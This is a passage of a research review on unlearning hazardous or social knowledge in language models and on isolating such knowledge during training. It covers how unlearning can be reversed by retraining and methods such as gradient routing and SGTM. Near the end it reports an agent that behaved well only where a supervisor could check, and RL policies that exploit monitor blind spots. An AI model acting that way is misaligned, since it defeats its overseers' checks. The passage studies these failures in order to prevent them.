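AI safety researchers have mainly used unlearning to remove technical knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. In 2024, Li and collaborators introduced WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for such knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts the activations in some of its layers, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. RMU lowered scores on the hazardous questions and mostly preserved general performance.

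RMU is localized in that it acts on a few layers, but it doesn't first establish which weights contain the knowledge. It also disrupts the activations directly. This makes the third premise especially doubtful, because a model could produce disrupted activations for a topic while its weights still contain everything it learned about that topic.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found signs of this. They tested RMU and another method, LLMU, on WMDP and on a new set of biology questions. Simple rewording, or five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy can only rise that much if it starts below 10%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. A score that low on a four-option test suggests that something is interfering with the model's answers, because a model that had only forgotten would still guess.

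They also trained the models on unrelated data, and performance returned almost to its original level. That data can't have taught the models the missing biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a precise definition of what it would mean to remove a fact. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 and that the model had learned that date instead. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights afterwards should give no clue as to which of the two the model had learned. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, this condition is

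I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells you about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it by retraining. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another and made Llama 3 8B unlearn them all. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Since the retraining facts contained no clues to the test facts, any that came back must have been in the weights. The recovery rate is

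recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with each of the three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. These facts included the dates of historical events and answers to a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

The rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it also counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions and the unlearned model scores 70.4% after retraining, the ratio is 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores gives 45.4/55, or about 83%, so most of the knowledge would still have come back.

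Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back the dates that RMU was supposed to remove.

They also built a case where they knew the facts had survived unlearning. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Its accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while it still got 82% of the others right. But the first half hadn't changed, so the facts were still there. Retraining quickly brought the accuracy back up to 83%.

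### Planted facts and natural ones

Facts added in a short period of extra training may be easier to remove. In another experiment with random birthdays, the recovery rate after retraining was below 35% for two of the three removal methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods had removed nearly all of the birthdays. With the third method, RMU, the model recovered most of them.

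The way a model learns a fact may also affect how easily the fact can be unlearned within one dataset. *Grokking* is a network's delayed shift from memorizing its training examples to learning a pattern that generalizes. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) found that individual TOFU examples that showed a similar shift were easier to unlearn with every method tested.

This makes it harder to apply the controlled experiments to ordinary models. Lee and colleagues, Boglioni and colleagues and Qian and colleagues all planted their facts, because otherwise they couldn't have known where the facts were. Guo and colleagues studied facts from ordinary training, so their retraining result is better evidence that knowing the location helps in practice, though it comes from one task about sports. Boglioni and colleagues caution that locating knowledge after training may not always be realistic,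 and they suggest confining sensitive data to known weights from the start.

### What a social version would need

No one seems to have published an attempt to unlearn theory of mind and then test whether it returns. Matlin and colleagues came closest when they used unlearning on documents about social life, but they were checking where the ability came from. None of the studies of self-knowledge described earlier involved unlearning it. When Steele and colleagues deleted the belief router's directions, they left the weights unchanged, so the ability would return as soon as they stopped intervening.

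A convincing attempt would need a test set that covers the ability, and false-belief stories alone are too narrow. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) has a wider range of items, covering, for example, whether someone believes or doubts a claim, whether one person is helping or coercing another, and which of two people is the boss. In most items, changing one word or detail in the context reverses the right answer, so it is harder for a model to answer correctly just by recognizing the general topic. The paper has separate items for physical reasoning.

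For Kumar and Garrabrant's purposes, the test set should also include tasks in which the model has to predict what an inspector will approve of and use that prediction. Otherwise a developer could remove the model's ability to answer questions about James's keys but leave its ability to impress inspectors.

The removal of self-knowledge would need to be tested separately. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's theory of mind can be separated from its tendency to attribute a mind to itself. Success at removing one would therefore be weak evidence about the other.

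The developer would also need a set of abilities to keep, none of which should require the ability being removed. If a model without theory of mind does worse at explaining a character's motives in a novel, that is part of the intended removal rather than a side effect. Stories about outdated photographs would again be the most informative controls. Chemistry questions should also be included, though they are an easier test. In preliminary work, Boglioni and colleagues found that some methods performed poorly when the details to forget and those to keep were of the same type, such as two sets of email addresses.

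Close controls could also show that the goal is impossible as stated. If Sahin is right that one mechanism handles both mistaken beliefs and outdated photographs, no edit can remove that mechanism and keep the ability to reason about photographs. The developer would have to accept losing that ability or look for a mechanism more specific to people.

The recovery test is the hardest part to design. Deeb and Roger note that their method works only when knowing some of the facts doesn't help a model guess the others, so it doesn't suit abilities such as coding. Theory of mind has the same problem. If a model retrains on 500 false-belief stories and then solves 100 new ones, it may have recovered the old ability or learned it again from the 500 stories.

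One solution is to retrain on text that can't teach the ability, as Doshi and Stickland did with unrelated data. If a model starts solving false-belief stories again after further training on chemistry, unlearning hadn't removed the ability. Another is to give the same stories to a comparison model that never had the ability. If that model needs 50,000 stories to reach a score that the unlearned model reaches after 50, the unlearned model had probably kept most of what it needed. Training such a comparison model would be expensive, though a small one might be enough for a first experiment.

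Some social knowledge consists of fairly independent facts, such as which gifts cause offence in which country. The original retraining test could work for these and for arbitrary facts about the model itself. The table gives a possible design for each case.

| What to remove | Close controls to keep | How to test for recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a character believes | What an outdated photograph or timetable shows | Train on text without people, then test again |
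| Which gifts cause offence in which country | Which crops grow in which country | Retrain on half the removed facts and test on the rest |
| Facts about the model, such as its name and developer | The same facts about other models | Retrain on some of the removed facts and test on the rest |

Failing to recover the knowledge would still not prove that it was gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if each hidden fact sits in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts may not bring back the others. For an ability the model can exercise in several ways, researchers would also have to try different kinds of question and let the model reason in writing before it answers.

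## Can a model be trained so that unwanted knowledge is kept apart?

Developers could choose which weights will hold a subject before training a model, instead of searching for them afterward. Boglioni and colleagues did this with their invented people so that they could grade unlearning methods. If this also works for real subjects, developers would already know which weights to delete, even for knowledge that ordinary training would have spread widely through the model.

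### Routing the gradients

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a general way to keep unwanted knowledge apart during training. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text, where 1 lets an update through and 0 blocks it. The whole model still processes the text, so the mask limits only which weights the text can change.

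Their main test used short children's stories and a model with 28 million parameters. The unwanted subject was trees.

1. They labelled every story that contained a word such as "forest", "tree" or "woodland", which was 20% of the stories.
2. They added new neurons to some of the model's MLPs.
3. They trained the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the labelled stories, they reduced the learning rate of the original parts of those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that the learning went mainly to the new neurons.
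4. They deleted the new neurons and trained the model briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

An alternative to gradient routing is data filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training. When Cloud and colleagues labelled every tree story, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain on trees. When they left some tree stories unlabelled, gradient routing removed more knowledge of trees than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 tree stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text they routed.

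Another experiment used a model with 700 million parameters and routed only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccines", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the initial damage wasn't specific to virology. After repair training on web text and retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, compared with 0.03 on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the loss calculation hardly changed the virology figure.

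### Why unlabelled text may follow

Cloud and colleagues call the effect behind these results absorption. They suggest that training on the labelled text builds useful features in the reserved region, and that these features are also active on unlabelled text about the same subject. This would reduce the model's errors on that text, leaving less for the other weights to learn.

Suppose a correct prediction about trees is 10, and the model computes it as r + f, where r is an ordinary weight and f a reserved one. Both start at 0, and labelled stories change only f. If f has reached 8 when training on unlabelled stories begins, the remaining error is 2. The unlabelled stories change both weights equally, so r ends at 1 and f at 9, and deleting f lowers the prediction from 10 to 1. If the labelled stories were filtered out instead, there would be no f, and the unlabelled stories would raise r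 to 10.

The training order matters, though. If labelled and unlabelled stories alternate from the start, f learns only twice as fast as r. f ends at about 6.7 and r at about 3.3, so a third of the knowledge remains after deletion.

A real network could do better, because the update to a neuron's value vector is proportional to how active the neuron is. Neurons that already respond to a subject should therefore learn more from new text about it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found a pattern like this in a model they had trained to keep Spanish apart from English. With the masks off, Spanish text produced much larger updates than English in the reserved weights, while English produced slightly larger updates in the other weights. This supports absorption, but we can't tell from the size of an update what the model learns from it.

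### Masking more strictly

The version of gradient routing that Shilov and colleagues developed is called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It treats text in three ways.

- Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole model but changes only the reserved weights.
- Text confidently labelled as harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
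- All other text trains the whole model as usual.

The earlier method blocked gradients at the activations. This also altered the updates to weights further back and let unwanted text change some weights it was supposed to leave alone. SGTM calculates the full gradient, then discards the part for the unreserved weights.

In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus about one million Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. Leakage was lower in larger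 models across the range tested (8 to 64 million parameters).

SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever any labels were missing, but it also slowed the learning of English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model finished training about as good at English as the filtered model was 80% of the way through.

A second experiment was more realistic because its labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a filter that dropped biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance. A higher figure is better for biology, which they wanted to remove, and worse for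 every other subject.

| Subject | Filter for biology | Stricter filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on culture, geography and history because they spent the same compute on fewer subjects. The paper also reports a 6% penalty for SGTM in these areas. Shilov and colleagues emphasize that SGTM removed more biology than either filter at any given level of performance on the neighbouring subjects. But the simple filter also has an advantage, since its final penalty in those neighbouring subjects was much smaller. A developer who can accept a little more remaining biology might well prefer it.

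The removal was hard to reverse by retraining. The SGTM model and the model trained with the stricter filter both needed 350 steps of further training to match an ordinary model at biology. The model trained with the simple filter needed 325, and a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50. The 350 steps contained about 91 million tokens of biology, roughly two thirds as much as the original training text, so the SGTM model had to learn most of the subject again.

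SGTM's slightly worse general performance could have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general performance. SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the model trained with the simple filter, but it improved faster at the beginning, so some of the removal was probably superficial. All these results measure how well a model predicts text, because the models were too small for exams on hazardous knowledge to be informative.

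### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) scaled the idea up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small extra MLP to every layer for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on text about one of these subjects always updates that subject's module, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. After training, a developer can switch each module on or off separately, so one run gives 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would need a new run for each.

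With complete labels, GRAM worked nearly as well as filtering the training data at every model size, though Roland and colleagues trained the models with 2 and 5 billion parameters only once. GRAM also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but this test used only about half a million tokens. They also tried a simpler method, training a model on filtered text and then adding a LoRA adapter for each subject, and it did similarly well.

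GRAM had a clearer advantage when half the training text was unlabelled. On the switched-off subjects, the GRAM model performed like an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA. Even with GRAM, then, a good deal of what an ordinary model learns about these subjects remained. Roland and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption but say they haven't verified this directly.

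### A part for social reasoning

None of these three studies tried to separate social reasoning. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) used a different method to build models with a part intended for it. They took two models with about 1 billion parameters and made four copies of every layer, called experts, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. In each layer, a small router sends each token to one of the four experts.

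They gave the experts their roles with only 3,055 worked examples. GPT-4o labelled each phrase of the reasoning in these examples, and only the matching expert learned from that phrase. They then trained the router on the same examples, and finally the whole model on 939,000 instruction examples without these labels. The experts kept their roles after this last stage. For instance, the router still sent most tokens in a test of empathy to the social expert.

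Removing the social expert slightly improved mathematics scores, whereas removing the logic expert lowered them a lot. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that removing an expert generally harms tasks in its own domain. Social tasks were less cleanly separated, since removing the world expert also significantly harmed performance on the social questions in BBH, a collection of reasoning tests. In the model built from OLMo 2, removing single experts had less clear effects on BBH and MMLU.

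The choice of questions may explain some of this. GPT-4o had sorted the BBH tests into domains, and its social group consisted of film recommendations, the plausibility of sentences about sport, sarcasm, and puzzles about who is lying. None of these is a false-belief test, and questions about sport presumably need knowledge of the world. In 2026 the team extended the experiment to a model with 3 billion parameters. According to the project page of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), by AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, some groups of questions again relied on distinct experts, while others drew on several.

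Even a clean result would be weak evidence that knowledge can be permanently removed. Every expert began as a full copy of layers that already held whatever the original model knew about people. Deleting the social expert leaves three other copies, and nothing in the training was meant to erase social knowledge from them. AlKhamissi and colleagues wanted a model that people could interpret and steer, which is an easier goal than building a model without social abilities.

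### Would it work for knowledge of people?

Social knowledge would be harder to label than Spanish or biology because it has no comparable boundary. Almost any text reveals something about what its writer or readers want. Labelling is already imprecise for hazardous biology, where a classifier mentioned by Shilov and colleagues catches 98% of the relevant text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless.

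Absorption might make up for some missing labels. In the Spanish experiment, however, the unlabelled text was the same kind as the labelled text. If a developer labelled only novels and advice forums, absorption would also have to reach sources such as audit reports. The best evidence that absorption can reach beyond the labels is that when Cloud and colleagues routed the single word "California" to one entry of the residual stream, that entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Reaching audit reports from advice forums is a larger step and may be much harder.

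A more basic problem is that the text a developer wants to keep also trains social abilities. SGTM trains on harmless text with the reserved weights switched off. In the example with r and f, suppose recipes and contracts need the same prediction as the unwanted text. Training on them with f at zero would raise r to 10, and deleting f would then change nothing. Entity tracking helps predict almost all text, and models also seem to use it to track beliefs. So this part of theory of mind would probably end up in the shared weights however carefully a developer labelled the stories about people. GRAM makes this even more likely, because it keeps all attention in the shared part of the model.

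General knowledge about people, such as what embarrasses them or what inspectors tend to overlook, is a better candidate for separation because it is more like a subject. But it bears on many other subjects, including history, law, medicine and fiction, and removing biology with SGTM already set the model back 38% in medicine, chemistry and the environment. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could supply removed information in the prompt, so a description of the inspectors' habits might restore what the model needed to impress them.

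A fairly small experiment could test these predictions. Researchers could route writing about social life to a GRAM module, keep stories about outdated photographs in the ordinary text, and compare the result with a filtered model. If the argument about shared mechanisms is right, switching off the module should reduce accuracy on questions about faux pas much more than on questions about false beliefs.

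It may be easier to separate a behaviour than the knowledge behind it. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts in a small grid world where the supervisor could check only some of the squares. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid ghosts on squares it could identify as checkable, and to head for nearby ghosts on the others. With gradient routing, the two behaviours developed in separate parts of the network, and when only the diamond part was used, the agent went for diamonds even where the supervisor couldn't check. The problem is close to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about a system that aims at its inspectors' approval, though the setting is very simple.

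*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies this approach to language models with 8 billion parameters, using monitors that have systematic blind spots. The method routes updates into adapters attached to a frozen pretrained model. The frozen weights keep whatever knowledge of people the model gained in pretraining, so deleting an adapter can remove a learned behavior that exploits the monitor, but not the knowledge that made the behavior possible.
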